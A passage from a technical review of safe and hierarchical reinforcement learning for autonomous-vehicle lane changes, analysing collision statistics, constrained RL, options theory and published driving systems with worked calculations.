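so with $r = 1/p$ the variance is itself about $1/p$. For a crash probability of 1 in 10,000 and a penalty of 10,000, the lower limit is 9,996, and the standard deviation is about 100. Without crashes it could not exceed 1. To estimate a policy's average return with a standard error of 0.1, a program needs at most 100 runs if there are no crashes and about a million if there are. It must also wait 10,000 runs, on average, for the first crash. With the target that the 2016 paper mentions, a probability of one in a billion, the wait is a billion runs.

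Designers can partly work around this by penalising close approaches as well as crashes, so that the program receives a signal long before anything collides. The policy then learns to avoid whatever the designer counted as close. The reward used by Makantasis and colleagues counts only vehicles in the same lane, so the ego vehicle receives no penalty for a car coming up at 33 m/s in the left lane until it has moved into that lane itself. Designers can also use a simulator to stage dangerous scenes far more often than they occur on the road, but only scenes that somebody thought of.

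The argument also depends on whether chance affects the outcome. In the test where the dynamic-programming planner of Makantasis and colleagues never crashed, the other vehicles kept a constant speed and stayed in their lanes. The planner had this information, so each plan had one possible outcome, and its average return was the return of that outcome. A planner that maximises this return avoids every avoidable crash, provided that the penalty outweighs any reward gained by crashing. When drivers are less predictable, maximising the average return no longer guarantees this.

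A trained policy might never crash, but training does not prove this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard safety constraints belong outside the learning. In their design, the network learns only what the car should aim for, and a planner that does not learn searches for a trajectory that avoids the predicted positions of other vehicles. In their experiments, these trajectories covered one second. If the ego vehicle is 10 m behind a braking truck, a one-second trajectory with full braking passes this test because 5 m remain at the end, even though a crash one second later is already certain. In their 2017 paper, they added the missing condition that a fallback manoeuvre must always remain available.

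### Constraints on the average and on the worst cases

One reply to the rare-event argument is to separate safety from the reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the program adds up a separate cost and looks for the highest return among the policies whose expected cost stays within a limit $d$. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and nothing else has a cost, the expected cost is the probability of a collision per run. A limit of 0.01 then permits an average of one collision per hundred runs.

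*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves one of the stronger results of this type. Because it is uncertain exactly how the vehicle or robot will respond to commands, the program draws many plausible models of the response and accepts only a policy that keeps the expected cost below the limit in all of them. With high probability, the limit then holds in every training episode and for the finished policy. The proof requires a known bound on how far reality can differ from the initial model, and at least one policy that is safe from the outset.

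The result still concerns the average cost. Vignola and colleagues state that it does not guarantee a cost below the limit in every run, and that "with high probability" refers to the randomness of the learning process. The proof also does not cover a limit of zero, which would mean that collisions have probability zero, since costs are never negative. It requires a starting policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a positive margin, and no policy can have a cost below zero.

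The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes limits on expected, probabilistic and state-wise quantities. Only a state-wise limit applies at every moment of every run. Vignola and colleagues leave state-wise limits to future work.

Risk-sensitive learning changes which average the program optimizes instead of adding a limit. A common choice is the conditional value at risk, the mean of the worst outcomes, and Li and colleagues train on the worst quarter. A crash that happens once in 10,000 runs makes up 4 in 10,000 of that quarter, so its penalty counts only four times as much as in the ordinary average. For crashes to dominate, a designer would have to train on a fraction of outcomes about as small as the crash probability, and it would again take thousands of runs to get any outcomes in that fraction.

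Li and colleagues simulated a car crossing intersections without traffic lights and counted the runs that ended in a collision or a breach of traffic rules. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in 21.1 per cent of runs, a version with a constraint on the average cost in 12.4 per cent, and a version that learns the whole distribution of returns in 14.6 per cent. The best of their own systems, which combines training on the worst quarter with a safety filter, failed in 4.5 per cent. These methods reduced failures, but a policy with a safety guarantee would have none as long as its assumptions held.

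They added the filter because the learned policy "still lacks formal safety guarantees", but the filter does not provide one either. It predicts that other vehicles will keep a constant velocity, while the simulated drivers speed up and yield. It also relaxes the safety condition whenever the networks that estimate risk are confident. This lets the car drive less cautiously, but it removes the strict inequality that the proof of invariance requires.

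### What collision-free tests can show

Testing might provide a guarantee even though training does not. The relevant result is easy to miss because Makantasis and colleagues cite the wrong lemma for it. They write that some very rare events will never have occurred in a learning algorithm's training, so nobody can be sure that it will handle them correctly. For a formal proof, they cite Lemma 2 of the 2017 paper, which instead gives the minimum safe following distance.

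Lemma 1 comes closest to what they need. If an event has a probability $p$ below 0.1, then $1/p$ independent samples all miss it with probability at least $e^{-2}$, or about 14 per cent. For small $p$, the actual probability is about 37 per cent. A program can easily train for 10,000 runs without encountering a crash that happens once in 10,000 runs. The lemma shows only that training gave the policy no chance to learn from such a crash, not that the policy would act wrongly. The separate argument about rewards is in the 2016 paper.

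Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use Lemma 1 to make a point about tests, namely that a dangerous system may well pass $1/p$ of them. The same reasoning yields a rule of thumb for any test without collisions. The probability of no collision in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

as the upper end of what the test leaves plausible, at 95 per cent confidence. No collisions in 100 runs is therefore compatible with a true rate of 3 per cent. Makantasis and colleagues ran their policy with the safety rules under several conditions, including noisy measurements, trucks and rain, for about 1,100 collision-free runs in total. If one may pool these conditions, the limit falls to about 0.3 per cent.

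To show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy crashes less than once in 10,000 runs, engineers need about 30,000 runs without a collision, or about 47,000 if one collision occurs. The policy also has to be much safer than claimed to have a fair chance of passing. One that crashes on average once in 10,000 runs completes 30,000 without a collision only 5 per cent of the time, while one that is ten times safer does so 74 per cent of the time.

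The rule works for distances too. To show that a car has fatal crashes no more often than human drivers, the car must cover about three times the distance that people drive per fatal crash, without having one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume one death per million hours of driving, or roughly 30 million miles, which gives 90 million miles. Official US statistics show a lower death rate for human drivers, about 1.26 per 100 million miles in 2023, which raises the required distance to about 240 million miles (380 million km). A hundred cars driving day and night at 30 mph would take about nine years to cover it. By comparison, the 1,100 runs of Makantasis and colleagues total about 1,300 km.

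Simulated miles are easy to accumulate, but the limit they place on the failure rate holds only for traffic like that in the test. When Li and colleagues moved their filtered policy from mixed journeys at about 20 vehicles per kilometre to left turns across traffic at about 30, its failure rate rose from 4.5 to 7.9 per cent. A simulator would have to reproduce human driving, including its recklessness, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it harder to validate such a simulator than to build a safe car. They add that changing even one line of the planning code creates a new system, so the count of miles starts again from zero.

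## How hierarchical reinforcement learning passes a decision down to the controls

A safety guarantee has to cover the commands that reach the steering and brakes, so it matters how a choice such as "change left" becomes those commands. Farazi and colleagues pointed to hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one policy chooses a manoeuvre and another level carries it out. The theory dates from the 1990s, was not specific to cars, and begins by defining a manoeuvre.

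### A lane change as an option

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a course of action that may last several time steps. An option $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$ has three parts. The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the option may start. The internal policy $\pi$ chooses the low-level actions while the option runs. The termination condition $\beta$ gives the probability that the option ends in each state. In the paper's example of opening a door, the option may start only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob and turn it, and it ends once the door is open. A single steering command is also an option, one that always ends after one step.

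For "change left", $I$ might contain every state with a lane to the left, $\pi$ might be the rule that steers and accelerates, and $\beta$ might be 1 when the car is within 0.2 m of the new lane's centre and 0 otherwise. The definition does not require the car to get there without a collision. A designer can remove states where the gap is too small from $I$, but must first find out which states those are, which depends on $\pi$.

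*An automatic driving decision control algorithm based on hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an upper policy chooses an option every five seconds: keep the lane, change left or change right. A lower policy carries out the option by issuing steering and throttle commands ten times a second. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s, with a truck 40 m ahead at 20 m/s and a car in the left lane 40 m behind at 33 m/s. The upper policy chooses "change left" once, and the lower policy issues fifty commands. Suppose the first forty accelerate the ego vehicle at 2 m/s² and the last ten hold its speed, while all fifty steer it into the left lane. The upper policy does not choose again until the option ends, with the ego vehicle in the left lane at 33 m/s, 24 m ahead of the other car.

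Because options differ in length, a policy cannot compare them by the reward of the next step. Sutton and colleagues add up the rewards over the whole option and discount whatever comes afterwards by its duration. For an option $o$ that starts in state $s$ and lasts $k$ steps, the best achievable value is

$$Q^*(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q^*(s',o')\right]$$

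where $s'$ is the state in which the option ends and $o'$ ranges over the options available there. The duration can vary with the traffic, and the average runs over that too. With $k = 1$, this is the Bellman equation for single actions.

An action's duration can change the decision. The first worked example treated keeping the lane and changing left as one-second actions, with values of −20.9 and −11.95. Suppose the lane change instead takes five seconds and earns −2 in each of them before the car reaches the same state, worth −10. The five discounted rewards sum to −9.90 and the final state adds $0.995^5 \times (-10) = -9.75$, so changing left is worth −19.65. That is still better than keeping the lane, but only by 1.25. At −3 a second, changing left would be worth −24.6, and keeping the lane would be better.

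Q-learning can be applied to options by making one update each time an option ends. The update for a lane change uses only the starting state, the total reward, the duration and the final state. If the car behind came within a metre three seconds into the lane change and then dropped back, the update does not reflect this unless the reward included a penalty at that moment.

The guarantees that Sutton and colleagues prove concern the expected return. A planner with correct models of its options achieves the best return that those options allow. They also prove that abandoning an option whenever a fresh choice has a higher value does not lower the policy's expected return. In one of their simulations, an agent needed 600 steps to reach its goal when it had to finish each option and 474 when it could switch early. The best possible route took 425.

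This is a good argument for letting a car revise its lane change. In the earlier example with the third car, a policy that decides every five seconds would have missed the moment to turn back. But the theorem is about average return, so it does not show that another option can start while the car is straddling a lane marking, or that this option avoids the collision.

### From a bare label to a learned acceleration

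Designs differ in how much the upper level specifies and how much of the lower level is learned. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes seven two-level designs for CARLA, a driving simulator. The upper levels generally choose from a short list of manoeuvres, while the lower levels range from simple feedback controllers to trained networks.

At minimum, the upper level passes down a label that a fixed controller carries out. Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, train a policy that chooses among eight such labels for a simulated articulated truck. Two start a lane change, three set the time gap to the vehicle ahead at 1, 2 or 3 seconds, two raise or lower the desired speed by 1 m/s, and one leaves everything as it is. The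 IDM then computes the acceleration, and SUMO's lane-change model moves the truck sideways. *A Hybrid Input based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Change Decision-Making* (2025) uses only three lane labels. A planner then places a series of points between the car and its target, and a feedback controller follows them.

A fixed controller makes the result of a label easier to predict, but it also limits the trajectories the policy can command. In the running example, the ego vehicle must gain 8 m/s while changing lanes. The policy of Pathare and colleagues cannot command that manoeuvre directly, because it picks one label at a time and can raise the desired speed by only 1 m/s per decision.

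Shi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Decision and Control for Automated Lane Change Behavior*, present a four-stage system whose lower level learns part of its task. This system and the others from 2019 and 2020 described below are now dated, with small networks and simple simulated traffic, but later designs still divide the work in similar ways.

A deep Q-network decides whether to change lanes now. Its inputs are the distances to the vehicle ahead, to the next vehicle ahead in the target lane and to the vehicle behind in that lane, the speed differences to the two vehicles ahead, and the ego vehicle's own motion. They do not include the speed of the vehicle behind. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and a car is 40 m behind in the left lane, the network receives the same inputs whether that car is travelling at 25 or 33 m/s, so it makes the same decision. Over a five-second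 lane change at constant speed, the gap would stay at 40 m in the first case and shrink to zero in the second.

Next comes an adjustment of speed. An ordinary deep Q-network compares a few separate actions, whereas acceleration can take any value in a range. Shi and colleagues therefore restrict the value function to a parabola,

$$Q(s,a) = A(s)\,\big(B(s) - a\big)^2 + C(s)$$

in which three small networks compute $A$, $B$ and $C$ from the state, and the design forces $A$ to be negative. The parabola then opens downwards, so the best acceleration is simply $B(s)$ and its value is $C(s)$. With $A = -3$, $B = 1.2$ m/s² and $C = -40$, accelerating at 1.2 m/s² is worth −40, and holding the speed is worth $-40 - 3 \times 1.44 = -44.3$. The program needs no search.

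The drawback is that a parabola has only one peak. When a faster car approaches in the target lane, the ego vehicle can do well by accelerating in front of it or by slowing down to let it pass, while doing neither may be the worst choice. A downward parabola can't represent two good options with a bad one between them. Shi and colleagues argue that any smooth function is close to a parabola near its best action. Their reward also helps, because it defines a single target position, midway between the vehicle behind in the target lane and the nearer of the two vehicles ahead.

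That reward can be misleading too. Suppose the next car ahead in the left lane is far away, and the ego vehicle starts midway between the truck and the car behind, 40 m from each. To stay midway, it must drive at 26.5 m/s, the average of their speeds. After five seconds it is 7.5 m behind the truck and closing at 6.5 m/s, but the distance part of the reward is still at its maximum. A second term favours matching the speed of the slower vehicle ahead, so it favours slowing down. The weights determine which term has more influence, and neither term penalises a collision.

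Once the ego vehicle has adjusted its speed, a planner computes the reference trajectory from two fifth-degree polynomials, one for motion along the road and one for sideways motion. Both are functions of time, so they determine the vehicle's speed during the manoeuvre as well as its path.

The steering follows from a geometric rule called pure pursuit. The controller picks a point on the reference trajectory a distance $l_d$ ahead and steers along the circular arc that leads to it. If $\alpha$ is the angle between the car's heading and the line to that point, and $L$ is the distance between the axles, the front-wheel angle is

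$$\delta = \arctan\left(\frac{2L\sin\alpha}{l_d}\right)$$

To reach a point 20 m ahead and 0.2 m to the left, a car with 2.7 m between its axles needs a steering angle of about 0.15 degrees. A longer look-ahead distance makes the steering smoother but less accurate. The formula does not take other vehicles into account.

Shi and colleagues write that the decision layer "supervises the driving environment and guarantees safety", but it is a network trained to maximise a reward based on distances and speed differences. Their evidence consists of learning curves, a recorded lane change and a test of the speed adjustment in which the ego vehicle starts at 17 m/s, 68 m behind a vehicle doing 35.5 m/s. That vehicle is pulling away, so the test provides little evidence about avoiding it. The surrounding cars follow the IDM and never leave their lanes, so the accident with the third car cannot happen.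 The researchers report no collision rate.

### Learned manoeuvres and waypoints

The lower level can also learn a separate way of driving for each label. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Decision-Making without Reliance on Labeled Driving Data* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2020), a master policy selects driving in lane, left lane change or right lane change. Each manoeuvre has one network for steering and another for acceleration, and these run forty times a second. They output changes to the current wheel angle and acceleration instead of new values, which prevents sudden jumps. The acceleration can change by at most 0.2 m/s² per step, so going from 0 to 2 m/s² takes at least a quarter of a second.

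This design has something like an initiation set, since the master policy can choose only from a list of available manoeuvres. The list depends on the lane, so a car in the left lane cannot change left, but it does not depend on the gap. A lane change ends when the car's centre crosses the line. It succeeds and earns 100 points if the car then drives for five seconds without hitting anything or crossing a marking. A failed lane change loses 100 points.

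The master policy has a different reward, which gives 1 point per step in the fast lane, 0.5 in the slow lane and 200 for reaching the destination. A collision earns nothing and ends the run. Each step lasts a fortieth of a second, and later rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. Far from the destination, staying in the fast lane is therefore worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ points and staying in the slow lane 50. Waiting one second in the slow lane for a safer gap loses about 16.5 points. A crash loses all 100, so the expected loss from changing lanes immediately is smaller than the loss from waiting if the probability of a crash is below about 16 per cent. The manoeuvre networks presumably crash much less often than that, because they learned from their own penalties, but the master policy's reward gives it little reason to wait.

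Duan and colleagues compared the hierarchical policy with a flat policy in 20 simulated trips. The flat policy stayed in its lane because it had often collided when trying to change lanes during training, and its trips took about 25 per cent longer. Duan and colleagues describe the result as smooth and safe decision-making but give no collision rate.

Chen, Dong and colleagues, in *Attention-based Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Change Behaviors in Autonomous Driving*, put both levels into one network. It scores the same three manoeuvres and outputs a steering angle and an acceleration for each, and the car applies the pair for the highest-scoring manoeuvre. The chosen manoeuvre can change at every step because no termination condition holds it in place, so each choice is a one-step option in Sutton and colleagues' terms. This keeps the car from committing to an outdated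 manoeuvre, but choosing a manoeuvre no longer ensures that the car carries it out consistently.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on racing tracks with other cars, using camera images as input. A flat policy completed 67.2 per cent of its laps, and the final version, which added a hierarchy, a memory and an attention mechanism, completed 73.5 per cent. The hierarchy alone accounted for about 3 points of the improvement. They write that the method "still guarantees safety at the same time", and cite those 3 points as the reason. If each figure rests on 100 laps, chance alone would shift it by 4 or 5 points. About half of the failures were collisions, so the final version crashed in roughly 13 of every 100 laps.

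Passing down a point on the road gives the lower level a more definite task. In *Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Naveed, Qiao and Dolan (2020) simulated a city street in CARLA with a stationary car blocking the lane and two cars moving in the next one. One network chooses whether to change lanes or to stay in the lane, either following it or waiting. A second network then picks one of three options for that manoeuvre. For a lane change, the options are target points, or waypoints, in the new lane for a fast, a normal and a sharper change. The software computes a target speed and passes it with the waypoint to a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, which calculates each correction from the current error, its running total and its rate of change.

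This system had no collisions in 200 test runs, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 1.5 per cent. When the networks operated the throttle, steering and brake directly, without the PID controller, the car collided in 4 per cent of runs and strayed over lane markings in 15 per cent, so the controller probably helped. But when the researchers added random noise to the networks' inputs, the version with the controller collided in 7 per cent of runs, and a version that used hand-written rules collided in 19 per cent. A network with a memory of the last few steps reduced the rate to 2 per cent. All three versions used the same controller, so the differences between them most likely come from the choice of manoeuvre and waypoint.

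| System | What the upper level passes down | What sets the speed | What steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathare and colleagues | One of eight labels | IDM | SUMO's lane-change model |
| Shi and colleagues | Change now, or not now | Learned acceleration beforehand, polynomial during the change | Pure pursuit |
| Duan and colleagues | One of three manoeuvres | A network for that manoeuvre | Another network for that manoeuvre |
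| Chen and colleagues | A manoeuvre with its own steering angle and acceleration | The same network | The same network |
| Naveed and colleagues | A manoeuvre and a waypoint | PID controller | PID controller |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | The lane to follow | Learned policy | The same learned policy |

### Which level learns first

When both levels contain networks, the designer has to choose the order in which to train them. Shi and colleagues trained the acceleration networks first, froze them and then trained the decision network. Duan and colleagues also trained the manoeuvres first. The theory of options supports this order, because Sutton and colleagues' results about choosing among options assume that the set of options is fixed. Once the lower level stops changing, training the upper level is the same kind of problem as training a policy with a fixed controller.

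The lower level has to be trained before there is an upper level to command it, so Li, Ma and colleagues used a simple rule to trigger lane changes. If the car ahead was slower than the target speed and the neighbouring lane was empty within the 100 m detection range, the controlled car changed lanes with a probability of one half. The lower policy was therefore trained only on lane changes that began with the neighbouring lane empty within that range. After the researchers froze it, the decision network could order a lane change with another car 40 m behind in that lane, which the lower policy had never encountered at the start of a lane change.

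Freezing the lower level also limits what the upper level can learn. In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, an agent that moves between rooms using only options that lead to doorways can never stop at a goal in the middle of a room. Likewise, if none of the frozen manoeuvres accelerates hard while changing lanes, the upper level cannot learn to use the 40 m gap safely, however long it trains.

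The upper level can also be trained first if a conventional planner stands in for the lower one. *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Yurtsever and Redmill, describes this method. For the first 1,000 training runs, the upper network set a target lane and speed, and a rule-based planner drove the car there. The network could set a new target only after the car was within 0.3 m and 0.3 m/s of the old one. The researchers then trained a lower network to follow the upper one. They chose this order to help exploration, because an untrained lower level would prevent the upper one from learning whether overtaking is worthwhile.

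The difficulty is that the upper network learns the consequences of its choices with one driver carrying them out and then works with another. It also learned under a rule that made it wait before changing its target, but during testing it could change its target at every step. The test placed the ego vehicle behind two slow vehicles that blocked both lanes. In 300 runs, the hierarchical controller got past them 97.67 per cent of the time and a flat controller never did. The hierarchy had an accident in 7 runs and the flat controller in none, where "accident" includes leaving the road or stopping on it. A car that never overtakes avoids the risks of overtaking, so the comparison does not show that the hierarchy drives worse. Even so, the hierarchy had accidents while carrying out the upper level's good long-term plans.

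Training both levels together avoids invented practice tasks and stand-in drivers, but neither level has a stable environment to learn in. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares this to several agents learning at the same time, where each agent is part of the others' environment. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017) describes how the result of an upper-level action can change whenever the policy below it changes.

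If the lower level changes lanes at constant speed early in training, choosing "change left" in the example ends in a crash, which the program stores. After the lower level learns to accelerate, the upper level still learns from the stored crash to avoid a manoeuvre that now works. It is more dangerous if a comfort reward gradually makes the lower level slower and gentler, because the memory then fills with successes that the car can no longer repeat.

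One remedy is to rewrite the stored experience. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes a method that replaces the upper level's recorded choice with the one most likely to make the current lower level produce the recorded commands. A 2017 hindsight method instead trains the upper level as if the lower level were already optimal. Roughly, if the upper level set a target of 33 m/s in the left lane and the car reached 29 m/s, the program records 29 m/s as the target.

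This remedy works less well in traffic, because other cars keep moving while the ego vehicle carries out the request. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021) shows that the instability returns in such environments. As the lower level improves, it reaches the same target sooner, when everything else is in a different place. A record of only "reached the left lane" does not distinguish a three-second change from a five-second one, although they leave very different gaps to the car behind. As its title indicates, the paper addresses this by making the arrival time part of the target.

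Joint training can also destroy the hierarchy. Klissarov and colleagues warn that when options are still changing and the agent may interrupt them freely, it can learn to end each one after a single step, which amounts to a flat policy. Li, Ma and colleagues give a related reason for training their levels separately, which is that the upper level may otherwise keep choosing the same behaviour. Neither problem is certain to occur, and Jin and colleagues did jointly train two policies that run at different rates.

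### What accurate execution leaves open

All of these systems turn a decision into motion that a car can attempt. But a tracking controller corrects only the car's deviations from its plan, not its distance to the car behind. If the plan is the five-second lane change at constant speed, better tracking would not prevent the collision, because the car would only follow the same plan more closely.

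An option with a safety guarantee would need conditions on all of its parts. Each state in $I$ would have to belong to a set of states with a way out, as in the braking truck example. The internal policy would have to keep the car in that set as long as other drivers behaved within the stated assumptions. Another option with the same guarantee would have to be available wherever the option could end or the upper level could interrupt it. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) builds safety conditions into its manoeuvres, but none of the four systems from 2019 and 2020 does.

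The lower level can even remove a way out that the car itself would have. In the system of Zhang and colleagues, the lower network chooses between accelerations of −1, 0 and 1 m/s². Put that controller into the ego vehicle, at 25 m/s behind a truck at 20 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s². If the truck brakes fully and the ego vehicle responds at once with all that its controller allows, it needs a gap of

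$$\frac{25^2}{2 \times 1} - \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 279 \text{ m}$$

to avoid a collision by braking alone. The earlier calculation, with brakes as good as the truck's, gave 18.75 m. In the researchers' test the slow vehicles held one speed throughout, so those vehicles never put this limit to the test.

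## Whether a hierarchy by itself lowers the collision rate

An extra level could make collisions rarer, because each level has a simpler task, or more common, because the car can fail at either level. Testing flat and hierarchical policies in the same traffic can show which effect is larger. Jin and colleagues did this with eight designs on a simulated three-lane motorway. One is flat and the other seven have two levels in some form. Two of the seven are the same hierarchy with and without a safety mechanism, so the comparison can also separate the mechanism's effect from that of the extra level.

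### How the two levels work together

The researchers' own hierarchy chooses a lane and a distance every second and issues control commands every tenth of a second. The lower network's input includes the curve to the chosen point, which the software recalculates relative to the moving car before each command. Once the car has crossed the line, the target lane is the car's own lane, so "change left" becomes "keep lane". Without this change, the lower network would still receive an instruction to move left.

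The two networks learn at the same time. The upper network's reward for each second is the average of the lower network's rewards during that second, except after a collision or a departure from the road. If nine commands earn 0 and the tenth ends in a crash with a penalty of 10, the average is −1, but the upper network receives the full −10.

The safety mechanism uses a risk score, which treats each nearby vehicle as the peak of a hill. In simplified form, the height of the hill at a point $\Delta x$ metres along the road and $\Delta y$ metres sideways from the vehicle is

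$$\rho = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta x^2}{X_s^2} + \frac{\Delta y^2}{Y_s^2}\right)\right]$$

where $X_s$ and $Y_s$ are minimum safe distances in the two directions. (The full formula adds a second term that depends on relative acceleration.) The software takes $g$ points along the planned curve, finds the highest hill at each one and computes a weighted average:

$$K = \frac{1}{g}\sum_{j=1}^{g} I_j \max_k \rho_j^k, \qquad I_j = 1 - e^{\kappa (j-g)}$$

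Here $k$ runs over the nearby vehicles, and $\kappa$ is a positive constant that makes points near the car count more than distant ones.

Once a second, the software scores the risk of the upper network's choice. If the score reaches a threshold, the software switches to whichever option below the threshold has the highest learned value. Ten times a second, it scores the curve again. If the risk is now too high, it applies the command with the highest learned value in the range between the lower network's command and a cautious rule-based driver's. The rule-based driver uses the IDM for speed and a standard path-following formula for steering.

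If a risk appears during that second, the plan also ends and the upper network immediately chooses again. In the earlier example with the third car, the decision to turn back could then have come up to 0.9 s earlier.

### Eight designs in the same traffic

The researchers trained each design for 2,000 runs with five random seeds and tested it in highway-env for 100 runs of at most 100 s. The surrounding cars followed the IDM and MOBIL and could change lanes into the ego vehicle's path. A second test used traffic from the highD recordings. In the table, "two clocks" means that the upper level decides every second and the lower level every tenth of a second. The rate per lane change is the collision rate divided by the average number of lane changes in a run.

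| Design | highway-env: lane changes per run | Collision rate | Rate per lane change | highD: lane changes per run | Collision rate | Rate per lane change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy | 1.11 | 0.01% | 0.009 | 0.68 | 0.02% | 0.029 |
| Learned decision, fixed controller | 6.22 | 0.33% | 0.053 | 5.73 | 0.20% | 0.035 |
| Two learned levels, one clock | 5.68 | 0.29% | 0.051 | 5.55 | 0.21% | 0.038 |
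| Path and controls from one learned policy | 7.89 | 0.10% | 0.013 | 6.96 | 0.05% | 0.007 |
| Two clocks, upper level picks a manoeuvre | 7.62 | 0.09% | 0.012 | 7.42 | 0.08% | 0.011 |
| Two clocks, upper level picks a point from a continuous range | 7.15 | 0.11% | 0.015 | 7.08 | 0.05% | 0.007 |
| Two clocks, upper level picks a lane and a distance | 8.19 | 0.07% | 0.009 | 7.39 | 0.05% | 0.007 |
| The same, with the safety mechanism | 8.03 | 0.03% | 0.004 | 7.07 | 0.02% | 0.003 |

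In highway-env the flat policy had the lowest collision rate, but it averaged only 8.9 m/s and about one lane change per run, while Jin and colleagues' hierarchy averaged 12.7 m/s and eight lane changes. They call the flat policy over-conservative and leave it out when calculating their improvement, so their reported 66.7 per cent reduction in collisions is relative to the best of the other hierarchical designs.

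The flat policy and the researchers' hierarchy without its safety mechanism both have about 0.009 collisions per lane change. Only the hierarchy with the mechanism does clearly better, at 0.004. The usual design in this field, which combines a learned decision with a fixed controller, does about six times worse than the flat policy even by this measure. So does the design in which both levels learn but act at the same frequency.

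Hierarchies compare more favorably with the flat policy on highD. The flat policy made so few lane changes there that its collision rate per lane change is 0.029, about four times that of the researchers' hierarchy without the mechanism. Jin and colleagues attribute all the designs' better results on highD to its lighter traffic.

The number of lane changes is not an ideal denominator either, because a car can also collide by closing in on a slower vehicle in its own lane, and a policy could lower its collision rate by weaving back and forth on an empty road. Dividing the highway-env rates by average speed instead approximates collisions per kilometre, and on that measure the flat policy again does better, with about half the rate of the best hierarchy. A fairer test would give every policy the same task, such as reaching the left lane within a kilometre, and count both the crashes and the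 failures to get there.

### What the percentages count

Jin and colleagues published their study in a robotics journal in October 2025. The preprint gives collision rates without saying what they are a percentage of. A rate of 0.33 per cent cannot be the share of runs that ended in a collision, because one run in 100 is already 1 per cent. It is also unlikely to be the share of control commands, because 100 runs contain up to 100,000 commands, and 0.33 per cent of 100,000 would be 330 collisions, more than three per run.

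The collision rates may be percentages of one-second decisions. A hundred full-length runs contain 10,000 such decisions, so a rate of 0.01 per cent would mean one collision. If this guess is right, the flat policy crashed once in 100 runs, the hierarchy with the safety mechanism 3 times, the same hierarchy without it 7 times, and the design with a fixed controller 33 times. The smaller rates may therefore rest on only a few collisions.

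Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between 7 and 33 collisions. It could easily explain the difference between 7 and 3, because a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in three even if the mechanism had no effect. The highD test shows a difference in the same direction, with 5 collisions against 2. The combined totals are 12 and 5, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. The flat policy's single collision in about 111 lane changes is compatible with a true rate of almost 5 per 100.

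If the published figures pool all five trained copies of each policy, the counts are five times larger and chance is a much less plausible explanation. Without the denominator, readers can't tell whether the figures are pooled.

The two versions of the hierarchy are otherwise a good comparison. In both tests the mechanism roughly halved the collision rate while speed and lane changes hardly changed, so the car did not become safer simply by staying in its lane. That last halving is due to the mechanism rather than the extra level. However, the reward also contains the risk score, with a weight of 5 against a penalty of 10 for a collision. If the version without the mechanism learned from the same reward, its result already includes some of the score's influence.

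### Why the risk score does not guarantee safety

The version with the mechanism still had collisions, and the formula helps to explain why. In the running example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s, with a truck 40 m ahead at 20 m/s and a car in the left lane 40 m behind at 33 m/s. Suppose the upper network is choosing between two points 125 m ahead, one in its own lane and one in the left lane. Assume $X_s$ is 20 m and $Y_s$ is 2 m, and ignore the second term. Because the planned curve has no timing, distances are measured to the other vehicles' present positions.

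The car behind then hardly affects the score, since its hill is only about 0.015 high at the nearest point of either curve. The truck accounts for most of the score, and its hill has an average height of about 0.40 along the curve that keeps the lane and 0.31 along the curve that changes left. These averages leave out the weights $I_j$, but no weights can reverse the order, because the lane change never scores higher than keeping the lane at any point where the truck has a noticeable effect.

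If the threshold lies between the two scores, the software therefore forbids keeping the lane and permits the lane change, even though at constant speed the lane change ends with the two cars touching after five seconds. The truck will have moved 32 m by the time the ego vehicle reaches the truck's current position. The closing speed of the car behind can affect the result only if $X_s$ depends on speed. The end of the curve, where the cars touch, does not count because $I_j$ is zero at the last point.

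Setting the threshold below both scores would not help, because the software would then take the option with the lowest score, which is again the lane change. The least risky option may still lead to a crash, whereas a hard safety check would refuse any option that might leave the car without a safe way out.

The repeated scoring does react as the car behind gets closer, but the responses available are weak. The commands the software considers include the lower network's own, so nothing changes if the network gives that one the highest value. The cautious alternative takes its speed from the IDM, which responds only to the vehicle ahead. While that vehicle is the truck, the IDM brakes, and the gap to the car behind closes faster. Early termination does not help if the software has already overridden the upper network's choice in that second, because risk can then no longer trigger it.

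### Why flat policies stay in their lane

The flat policy of Duan and colleagues also stayed in its lane, as did the one in *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. In the latter study, the hierarchy had 7 accidents in 300 runs and the flat policy had none. The two can't be compared by accidents per lane change, because the flat policy never overtook. If each successful overtake took two lane changes, as in the run that the paper illustrates, the hierarchy had a little over one accident per 100 lane changes.

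Zhang and colleagues tried to make the flat policy less cautious by having it choose more actions at random early in training. One version began with entirely random actions, and another had a random phase five times as long. Neither learned to overtake.

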